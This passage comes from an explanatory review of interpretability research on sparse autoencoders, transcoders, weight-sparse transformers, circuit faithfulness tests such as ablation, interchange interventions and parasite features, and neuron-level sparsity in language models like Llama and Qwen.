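2. The MLP layer processes the original activations, and the output autoencoder encodes the result, again keeping k features.
3. The method computes the derivative of each active output feature with respect to each active input feature.
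4. Training adjusts both autoencoders to lower the loss

error of both reconstructions + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|,

where Jᵢⱼ is the derivative and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is zero, the result is two ordinary TopK autoencoders.

The penalty can favor one set of features over another that reconstructs the activations equally well. Suppose two output features depend on two input features, a and b, as 0.5a + 0.5b and 0.5a − 0.5b. The absolute values of the four derivatives sum to 2. If the input autoencoder instead uses the features (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, each output depends on only one of them, with a derivative of about 0.71. The sum falls to about 1.41, so the penalty favors these features, which have two connections to the outputs instead of four.

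The k-squared bound makes the calculation practical. With 32,000 features on each side and a batch of 1,000 tokens, the full table of derivatives would have about a trillion entries. The TopK rule makes all derivatives zero except those between active features, which leaves 1,024 entries per token. For the MLP layers in the experiments, Farnik and colleagues could compute these with three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of autoencoders on Pythia-70m took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

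### Results and limits of the Jacobian penalty

In experiments on three Pythia models, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. At a suitable value of λ, the reconstructions were only slightly worse, and the loss was only slightly higher when they replaced the original activations. Larger values of λ worsened both, mainly through the output autoencoder.

An L1 penalty on the table of derivatives, like one on activations, can shrink every entry without making the table sparser. Farnik and colleagues checked for this by comparing different norms of the table. The norms that reflect total size fell, while those that depend mostly on the few largest entries stayed about the same. The derivatives had shrunk somewhat overall, but most of the change was an increase in sparsity.

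They also tested whether the sparsity reflects something the model has learned. The tables were sparser for trained models than for models with random weights, and the penalty made a bigger difference in the trained ones. This control is useful because Heap and coauthors, whom they cite, found that automated interpretability scores for ordinary autoencoders can be about as high on random transformers as on trained ones. Sparse connections may therefore be better evidence of learned structure than features that are easy to label.

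Although a derivative describes only the effects of tiny changes, here it usually predicted the effects of large ones well too. In 88 percent of 10,000 sampled pairs, the output feature was a linear function of the input feature, and in another 10 percent it was linear above a threshold. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input feature by 1, a large change given that the median activation was 2.5, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the effect for 97.7 percent of pairs. In most of the other pairs, the derivative was near zero but the output feature changed a lot, because the change in the input had crossed a threshold.

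The features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary autoencoders, which suggests that reducing connections doesn't automatically make individual units clearer. It may still help readers by leaving them fewer connections to consider for each output feature. Farnik and colleagues compare this to reading a Python function with five arguments instead of 32,000.

It is less clear how much the remaining connections explain. In one of the pairs with the largest derivatives, both features were active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the rest of the contraction. The connection between them may show only that the layer passes the same information along. Farnik and colleagues found the strongest pairs generally interpretable, but they consider proper interpretation a subtle problem and leave it to future work.

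The method has so far covered one MLP layer at a time, so it does not produce a graph of the whole model. It also does not make any connections between active features exactly zero, so a researcher has to choose a threshold for what counts as an arrow. The penalty applies to each token separately, so it encourages a sparse graph for each input but does not guarantee a sparse global graph.

### Transcoders with few connections

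Another design makes the global graph sparse directly. Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders give each feature a learned list of earlier features it can depend on, and this list is the same for every input. A mask sets all other virtual weights to exactly zero. This removes the interference weights outside the list, along with any useful ones.

During training, each replacement model runs in two ways. In one run, the features take the original model's activations as input, as in an ordinary transcoder. In the other, each feature receives only the contributions on its list. The training objective rewards short lists, accurate reconstruction in both runs, and agreement between the runs. Agreement matters because a sparse replacement trained only to match the original model's activations might learn to produce them differently from the original model.

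An early experiment on Pythia-70m had mixed results. The features and their connections often made sense, and reconstruction improved as the lists grew longer. But in the version studied most closely, the typical feature still had around 100 connections, and one that responds to capitalized words after "of" had 169. Many features died during training, and errors built up from layer to layer even when the mask removed nothing. The replacement model also copied its attention patterns from the original, so it did not explain those patterns.

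Some of the remaining density came from feature splitting. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, a later feature that depends only on whether the text is about an animal must have an arrow from each of them. A single "animal" feature would replace hundreds of arrows with one. An activation penalty can favor more specific features, which in this case make the causal graph denser.

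The mask is also large, because it needs an entry for every pair of features in every pair of dictionaries. With 16,000 features in each dictionary, that is 256 million entries for one pair of dictionaries. Including only pairs of features that are often active together would make it smaller, but the global graph would then depend on the data as well as the weights.

### What happens to activations when weights become sparse

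Weight-sparse transformers provide evidence about the opposite effect, that of sparse wiring on activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues report that residual stream activations became sparser as they set more weights to zero. They measured activation sparsity by kurtosis because residual stream values are almost never exactly zero.

A simple calculation may explain part of this effect. If a channel sums m independent inputs with the same distribution, its kurtosis is theirs divided by m. If each input has a kurtosis of 20, the sum of ten inputs has a kurtosis of 2, while the sum of 1,000 has a kurtosis of 0.02, close to that of a normal distribution. A channel with few incoming weights can therefore keep more of its inputs' sparsity. This is at most a rough guide, because the inputs in a real model are not independent.

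A possible confound in this result is that the models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each type of node. This rule affects everything that layers add to the residual stream, though it does not apply to the stream itself. If the rule was the same in all the models compared, it can't by itself explain why kurtosis rose with weight sparsity. But the trend might be weaker, or absent, in models without the rule.

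Gao and colleagues also varied the activation limit separately. Some activation sparsity gave a better combination of low loss and small circuits than weight sparsity alone, but too much made the combination worse. They also found that with sparse weights, more units could be active before features became polysemantic. The two kinds of sparsity may therefore partly substitute for each other in limiting superposition. A network with few connections is less able to spread a concept over many units, so it may not need as many units to be inactive.

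A feature can have few connections and still carry more information than whether it is active. Gao and colleagues tested whether they could restrict each activation in a circuit to one of two values without harming performance on the task. The results were noisy, but at a fixed total number of parameters, this generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights. Some channels needed more than two values. For example, one channel in the bracket circuit takes different values for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

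### Contributions are sparser than activations

A unit can be strongly active without affecting the output. When a network classifies an image of a panda, for example, some units may respond to the texture of leaves in the background but have no effect on the answer "panda". A unit contributes to an output only if it is active and has a causal effect, so counting the contributing units combines the two kinds of sparsity.

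In its simplest form, the contribution of unit i to an output y is

aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ,

its activation multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it. An attribution graph uses the same product for the strength of an arrow. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, mainly used a more stable version that averages derivatives over ten steps. They applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images, and measured how much each channel contributed to the class that the network ranked highest.

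The Hoyer index measures sparsity from 0, when all channels have the same size, to 1, when only one is nonzero. By this measure, the contributions were sparser than the activations at every layer examined and became sparser with depth.

If we count nonzero values, part of this result is automatic. With the simple formula, an inactive unit can't contribute, so there can never be more contributing units than active ones. The Hoyer index, however, can be lower for contributions than for activations. For example, if two units have activations of 10 and 1 and derivatives of 0.1 and 1, both contribute 1, so the index is 0 for the contributions and 0.77 for the activations. The consistent difference in ResNet-50 is therefore a finding about the network and not just a consequence of the definition.

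Causal sparsity also depends on which output is chosen. A channel that contributes nothing to "panda" may contribute to another class on the same image, so contributions summed over all outputs could be less sparse. Contributions can also be negative, unlike ReLU activations, so a strongly active channel may be evidence against the predicted class, which a list of active units wouldn't show.

Melander and colleagues used ablation to test whether the contributions identify channels that matter. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the contributions and another on the activations, and used each to find groups of channels associated with a class. For the class "black widow", removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen by contribution, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the other classes largely unaffected. Across a random sample of images and classes, they needed to remove fewer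 channels to eliminate a class when they chose them by contribution than by activation.

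## Whether a small circuit is the network's own mechanism

A person can follow the 12-node circuit that closes quotation marks in a weight-sparse transformer. But to treat that circuit as an explanation of the transformer, one needs an argument such as this:

1. The circuit reproduces the behavior when an experimenter ablates everything else.
2. Everything else was therefore idle.
3. No other small circuit does as well.
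4. So this circuit is the mechanism the network uses.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. Suppose two identical neurons each output 1 if a picture contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and a network answers "dog" if their sum is above ½. Setting either neuron to zero leaves every answer unchanged, so either neuron alone counts as a complete circuit. But the discarded neuron was just as active as the other and contributed just as much to the sum. Step 3 fails here too, because there are two equally small circuits. The example is artificial, but every step also has problems in trained networks.

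### How the ablation affects the result

Even step 1 depends on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates this with a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The circuit's score is the share of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John" that remains after the ablation. The researchers who discovered the circuit reported a score of 87 percent, but small changes to their test change the score a lot.

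| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole nodes | Much higher, with a median well above 100 percent |
| Use activations from other prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Make no distinction between token positions | Lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

A score above 100 percent means that the circuit's output favors "Mary" more strongly than the full model's does. Some of what the test removed must therefore have been working against the right answer. Averages also hide large differences between prompts, a few of which had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) responded to this kind of problem by judging three published circuits on the inputs where they differ most from the full model.

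Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a known program. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One connection in the transformer carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit has to include this connection if ablation means zeroing activations, which destroys the position information, but can leave it out if ablation means replacing them with activations from another input, which changes nothing here. Three automatic search methods that replaced activations in this way seemed to make mistakes when Miller and colleagues compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. All three were perfect when the correct circuit was defined with the same ablation as the search.

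There may be no single correct circuit for a set of prompts. Researchers who use zero ablation in GPT-2 study both how the model decides to produce a name and how it picks the right one, while those who use mean ablation take the first decision as given. Different circuits are acceptable as long as researchers state which question they are asking.

### Testing the circuits of weight-sparse transformers

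Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated OpenAI's weight-sparse experiment using two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a period or a question mark. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

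Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word after "when leo went to the woods," was "is", or "when" if the sentence was about a girl. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task needed about 10 nodes. The full model would not be expected to do the nonsense task, which suggests that the search can assemble a new mechanism from the model's parts instead of finding an existing one.

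The circuits for real tasks had similar problems. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and the circuit works only because the remaining nodes happen to be nearly inactive on every token except names. Some nodes also represent different things in the circuit and in the full model. One detects questions in the circuit, but its activation in the full model doesn't predict whether a sentence is a question.

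The most damaging test used new inputs. In the task with two names, the right continuation of "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" is "him". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, so matching the gender of the first name and taking the opposite of the second name's gender worked equally well. The full model was right 89 percent of the time on such prompts and 81 percent when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly match the first name. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 produced a circuit that met the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders were the same. They used the wrong rule, so someone who trusted them would have predicted the opposite of the pronoun the model usually gives on those prompts.

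LayerNorm explains part of this, because it rescales whatever remains after pruning. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the model adds 30 at right angles to it. The total length is √(10² + 30²), or about 31.6, so after rescaling to length 1, the component toward the answer is 10/31.6, or 0.32. If pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and a tenth of the rest, the length is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, and the component is again 0.32, so one node appears to contribute as much as all ten did. When Drori kept the scaling factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the scaling factors isn't a complete remedy.

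These results are weaker evidence against the original circuits than they may seem. Drori mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, while OpenAI's researchers used mean ablation. Drori acknowledges that mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it needed about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. One commenter's own experiments generally gave smaller circuits under mean ablation, but the commenter thought the evidence about changed nodes was very clear. Drori also blames the search method, not the training with sparse weights.

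In the 2026 conference version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues describe their validation as having "considerable rigor". Their best evidence is that ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damages performance. The one-neuron circuits in the dog example would fail this test, because removing either neuron does no damage. The test shows that the nodes matter, but not that they do the same thing in the full model as in the circuit.

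Another commenter suggested borrowing the safeguard of adversarial parameter decomposition, which would mean searching for the set of discarded nodes that does the most harm when ablated. A circuit could then no longer depend on removing everything that competes with it. The search has to use one ablation scheme for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit.

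### When a sparsity penalty creates the wrong mechanism

Transcoders add a risk because they replace a layer with an imitation. The imitation can give the same output as the layer by a different method, just as two programs can sort the same list in different ways. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example in which the sparsity penalty causes this.

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each number it receives, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With random inputs, the transcoder correctly learned these ReLU terms as features. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognizes this input and produces the whole answer. The layer has no special rule for the repeated input, but the memorized answer needs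 only one active feature, while the correct method needs three.

Suppose the extra feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), it writes its value to all three outputs, and the other features are off. On the repeated input, the result is (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the layer's output is (0.9, 1, 1) but the transcoder's is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). In the transcoder, each output depends on all three inputs, so the penalty on active features has produced an incorrect causal graph, with nine arrows where the layer has three.

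Memorization increased with both the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty. As the example shows, the transcoder's derivatives can differ from the layer's, and Olah mostly removed the memorization by also training the transcoder to match them. In a real model, a perfect match may not be desirable because superposition blurs the derivatives. Olah presents these results as preliminary, but one counterexample is enough to show that an accurate, sparse and readable imitation can be unfaithful.

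Cross-layer transcoders can make a different mistake by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from inputs of +1 and −1. In the first layer, four neurons such as ReLU(a − b − 1) detect the two ways each pair can differ. In the second layer, one neuron adds the four values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

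The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without any active features in the second. Eight features in the first layer served as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. The network itself cannot produce the answer without the second-layer neuron. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

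The penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2, while four separate features that each write one of those vectors have a total of 4. Computing something once in an early layer and writing it to many layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than using a separate feature for each layer.

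The evidence from real models is weaker. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model completes the text of a common software license. The cross-layer version looked like pure memorization, while the other showed general grammatical features plus a memorized correction. Nobody knows which explanation is right, because the model's true circuit is unknown.

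### Features just below the cutoff

An attribution graph omits inactive features, so it can predict the result of an intervention only if those features stay inactive. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that inactive features often become active after an intervention when they come from TopK autoencoders, which keep only the K highest-scoring features.

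Suppose K is 2 and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.95, so the third is inactive. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.1, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's value drops from 3 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 2.95. The graph, however, predicts that the second would fall to 2.9 and the third would stay at 0.

In five public pairs of autoencoders, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. For one pair in Pythia-70M, the median error of the graph's predictions was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li reduced the error to 0.121 by applying the predicted changes to all the scores, including those of inactive features, and then selecting the top K again. An autoencoder that keeps every positive score had an error of 0.075, because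 its features don't jump when they cross the cutoff.

The corrected graph predicted feature values better than the ordinary graph but predicted the model's behavior worse. In a test on subject-verb agreement, Li inserted the predicted feature values into Pythia-70M to forecast the change in its preference for the right verb. The average error was 0.285 for the corrected graph, 0.146 for the ordinary one, and 0.237 for predicting no change.

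Li traces this to the autoencoder's reconstruction error. When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction changes more than the model's activations do, and the reconstruction error shifts to make up the difference. Much of the switching therefore comes from the autoencoder's cutoff rather than from a change in what the model computes. A feature may be absent from a graph only because it narrowly missed the cutoff.

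### Many circuits for one function

Step 3 has been tested most thoroughly in networks small enough to check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They ran every subgraph as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

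The total somewhat overstates the disagreement, since two circuits can differ by a single unimportant connection. But the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Choosing the sparsest circuit doesn't settle which one is the network's own mechanism, because several can be equally sparse. It also isn't clear why one extra node should rule out an otherwise good explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of competing explanations, up to about four gates. Large models use each neuron for far more tasks, so they might be less ambiguous than these toy networks, but that remains to be shown.

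Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept any circuit that lets them do so. That seems reasonable when the candidates agree on every input and intervention of interest, but Drori's two pronoun rules agreed on the inputs used for the search and then disagreed on the next ones.

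### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a stricter test, because it compares a network with a proposed algorithm while both keep running in full. The standard method is the interchange intervention, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe for a single internal variable V:

1. Choose the units in the network that supposedly represent V.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
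3. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of V. Then run it on the base, but with V set to the source's value.
4. Run the network on the source and record the chosen units' activations. Then run it on the base, but with those activations copied in.
5. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

The share of pairs with the same answer is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

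The parity of three bits shows what the test can detect. Let V be the XOR of the first two bits, so the answer is the XOR of V and the third bit. For the base input 100, V = 1 and the answer is 1. For the source input 111, V = 0. Replacing the base's V with the source's changes the answer to 0. Copying the first gate's activation from the source to the base has the same effect in the chain of gates, and the chain passes the test for every pair of inputs.

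The lookup table fails the test no matter which detectors one copies. According to the algorithm, changing the base's third bit from 0 to 1 should raise the answer when the source has V = 0 and lower it when the source has V = 1. But the table's output is a sum of copied detectors, which depend only on the source, and other detectors, which depend only on the base. Changing the third bit therefore has the same effect whatever the source is. The test separates two networks that give identical answers on all inputs, as a test of mechanism should.

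Passing a test for causal abstraction is less informative than failing one. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a table of a network's inputs and outputs counts as a causal abstraction of the network. The table's graph has one arrow, so it is as sparse as a causal graph can be, but it doesn't explain how the network works inside. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms, one that combines "A or B" with "not both" and one that combines "A but not B" with "B but not A". Both had perfect accuracy, and together they fitted the neurons in 159 ways.

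Another difficulty is that V may not correspond to particular neurons. Researchers then train an alignment map to find a combination of neurons to treat as V. If the map can be any invertible function, it can match any network to any algorithm, so researchers usually restrict it to rotations or other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues show that this restriction isn't a sufficient safeguard.

In one example, a language model outputs "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. Its number direction is −1 for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. An added neuron is −3 for men and +3 for women, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A map can treat the direction halfway between the number direction and this neuron's direction as a single variable.

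Copying that variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man passes half of the difference in gender, 6/2 = 3, into the number direction. This raises the value along that direction from −1 to 2, and the verb changes from "is" to "are". The intervention itself created this connection, though the experiment makes it look as if gender controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and they also found such features in models trained on a grammar task and on two-digit addition. High accuracy under interchange interventions is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

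### Replacing mechanisms with simpler ones

The test also needs a candidate algorithm, which researchers usually have to guess. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) derives a simpler causal model from the network itself by replacing some units with constants or with linear functions of the remaining units. Replacing a unit with a constant removes all its incoming arrows. If the constant is 2 and the unit has an outgoing weight of 3, one can delete the unit and add 6 to the next neuron's bias. Each remaining unit stands for itself, so there is no flexible map that could create a parasite feature. Interchange interventions then show how well the reduced model matches the original.

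One existing method replaces the units whose activations vary least, but this choice depends on how the activations are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the variance 100 times as large. Asiaee instead ranks units by variance times the squared length of their outgoing weights, which this rescaling doesn't change. On rescaled copies of one network, the variance method kept sets of units with an overlap of 0.35, about what random choice would give, while Asiaee's method kept identical sets. Because the variance method can select different units when the function is the same, it can't be identifying the function's mechanism.

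There is also a guarantee. If D is the average squared error that the reduction causes in the network's output scores, and the top answer always leads by at least γ, the interchange-intervention accuracy is at least

1 − 4D/γ².

With D = 0.1 and γ = 2, this is 90 percent. The guarantee is weak when the network's top answers have nearly equal scores, since a small error can then change the answer.

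Asiaee found only small gains in interchange-intervention accuracy. In an image classifier, the choice of which units to remove hardly affected ordinary accuracy. After further training, even a network with units removed at random performed about as well as the original. Good task performance is therefore poor evidence that a reduced network kept the right parts.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing causal discovery algorithm can find an abstraction if the network's causal graph has low rank. Low rank is plausible where many neurons do similar work. The tests used mostly simulations, plus one network that does arithmetic.

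### Fewer weights but not fewer nodes

If sparse weights make mechanisms simpler, removing weights from a trained network should be an easy way to get simple circuits. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tried this with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights and trained the models further to recover accuracy. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that preserves the model's decision about whether the object is in the image.

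The search avoided two problems that Drori had found by requiring circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and by limiting how much LayerNorm could amplify the remaining nodes. Zhang also compared only circuits that matched their models equally well.

The circuits in the sparse models had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those in the dense model, but no fewer nodes. A dense circuit contained 15.0 percent of the model's 74,160 nodes on average, and the sparse circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. Without the limit on LayerNorm, the sparse circuits could look smaller. The slight increase isn't completely certain, because it was no longer clear for one of the sparsest models with resampled activations. No version of the test showed a clear decrease, however.

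This doesn't contradict the results on transformers trained with sparse weights. Zhang suggests that a network can organize its computation around sparsity if its weights are sparse during training, whereas pruning after training only removes parts of an existing computation. Nobody has yet trained the same vision transformer with sparse weights to test this.

The same study has some of the best evidence that circuits capture something real. Zhang damaged the model by removing 70 percent of its weights without retraining, then put back only the removed weights inside the dense circuit for one kind of object. Across all the objects, this undid 93 percent of the damage with one pruning method and 81 percent with another. Putting back the same number of weights from other circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42 percent. For the American alligator, accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent after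 pruning and returned to 92 percent when the weights in its circuit were put back.

So a circuit found by ablating nodes can also correctly predict the effect of intervening on weights. It can be a reliable guide to which parts of a network a decision depends on, even if other circuits would also pass the original test. But 15 percent of the nodes is about 11,000, and identifying them doesn't explain how the model recognizes an alligator.

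A claim about how a circuit works needs to be tested by making predictions about inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. OpenAI's bracket circuit passed such a test. It implied that the full model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and the model did. Many of Drori's pronoun circuits failed this kind of test, even though they were just as small and readable.

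## Measurements on the neurons of ordinary language models

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders add a second network to the model being studied, and designing a model to have sparse weights or activations usually means training a new one. Several groups of researchers argued in 2026 that the neurons of ordinary language models are already sparse enough to interpret, which would make these steps unnecessary.

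Studies of neurons in ordinary language models have measured three different things, which are often confused in the debate. One is the number of neurons that affect a particular answer, which is a form of causal sparsity. Another is the number of neurons a model needs on one token, which is closer to activation sparsity. The third is the number of different jobs a neuron has, which is neither kind of sparsity. A neuron that only marks plural nouns could be active on a tenth of all tokens, and one that fires once in a million tokens could do so for two unrelated reasons.

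### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues needed far fewer autoencoder features than neurons to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "are". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, attribute much of this kind of gap to what earlier comparisons counted as neurons. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. The earlier comparisons used the entries of that vector. But the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which pushes training to align meaningful quantities with neurons rather than with the vector's entries. In Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model from Meta, using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

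The rest of the gap came from the method of ranking neurons. The test uses pairs of sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measures how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The better method, called RelP, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the first sentence.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, the scaling factors of the normalization layers and the curved part of each neuron's activation function at their values on that sentence.
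3. Compute the derivative of the preference with respect to every neuron. This takes one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for the older method.
4. Multiply each derivative by the difference in that neuron's activation between the two sentences.
5. Average the results over 300 pairs and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

The neurons in Llama need one correction because each multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. Suppose the sums are 2 and 3 and the frozen factor is 1, so the activation is 6. Multiplying each sum by its derivative gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, a total of 12. RelP halves the derivatives at this multiplication, so the contributions add up to the activation of 6.

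Arora and colleagues used the frozen model only to choose the neurons. They tested the circuits in the original model on 40 new pairs for each of four sentence types, with everything outside the circuit held at its mean activation. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, although the count of 200 includes a neuron twice if it matters on two tokens. Circuits made of autoencoder features were about the same size. In two Gemma 2 models, the neurons came close to matching the features.

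This is good evidence that a narrow choice can depend on few neurons, but a circuit with few neurons can still have many arrows. In a separate experiment, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons and removed the weakest arrows between them. They needed about 100,000 arrows, by their estimate a tenth of the candidates, to preserve a little over 80 percent of the model's preference between two forms of a verb. That is an average of at least 100 arrows per neuron.

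They also repeated a well-known case study on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method identified 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model output the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron was usually enough to make the model output the state instead of its capital.

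These interventions support the labels on the groups, but the diagram omits the other 234 neurons. Like the attribution graphs it resembles, the diagram is simple partly because people chose what to include. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### One job per neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. By the same estimate, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

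In current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and these two signs, called poles, can have different meanings. One neuron in Arora and colleagues' verb circuits is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Counting each pole separately is reasonable because the sign determines whether the neuron adds its vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. But it makes neurons look simpler and doubles the number of units a reader has to learn.

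Studies in 2023 found far fewer interpretable neurons. Cammarata recalls that Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but Cammarata notes that the 90 percent figure also depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. For instance, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

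The essay also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first studied them. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

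Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller versions cover broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, smaller versions should instead mix more unrelated things. The published example of superposition in InceptionV1 was a car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination, so the network wasn't storing the car feature there.

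The essay's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning grows by small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that it had two unrelated meanings.

Changing the architecture while holding size and data fixed is a strong test, at least for this image model. Korznikov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained a small dense layer to imitate a large sparse one, and each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 neurons from the sparse layer. Both results could be right, because their dense layer had to reproduce a given set of fine distinctions, whereas a small network trained from scratch can learn coarser ones.

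Even if nearly all neurons have a single function, superposition may still matter elsewhere in the network. Llama's 458,752 neurons all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so many of their vectors must overlap. These overlaps create virtual weights between unrelated neurons, just as they do between features. A model whose neurons each have a single function could therefore still have a dense global graph.

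StefanHex considers the essay a valuable contribution but worries that the research community now vastly overestimates the state of the field. A comment on the same page questions whether a neuron's having "one job" is an objective property. A neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars might be detecting the front of a four-limbed object that moves forward, with two circles above a line. People have no use for that category, but this doesn't make it less coherent than "cat faces", which includes kittens, lions and drawings of Garfield.

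### Judging neurons by their effects

Studying what the network does with a neuron's activation is one way to avoid arguing about which inputs belong together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons it affects. They do this in many contexts and group similar circuits into "modes". Two inputs that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the network processes them in much the same way.

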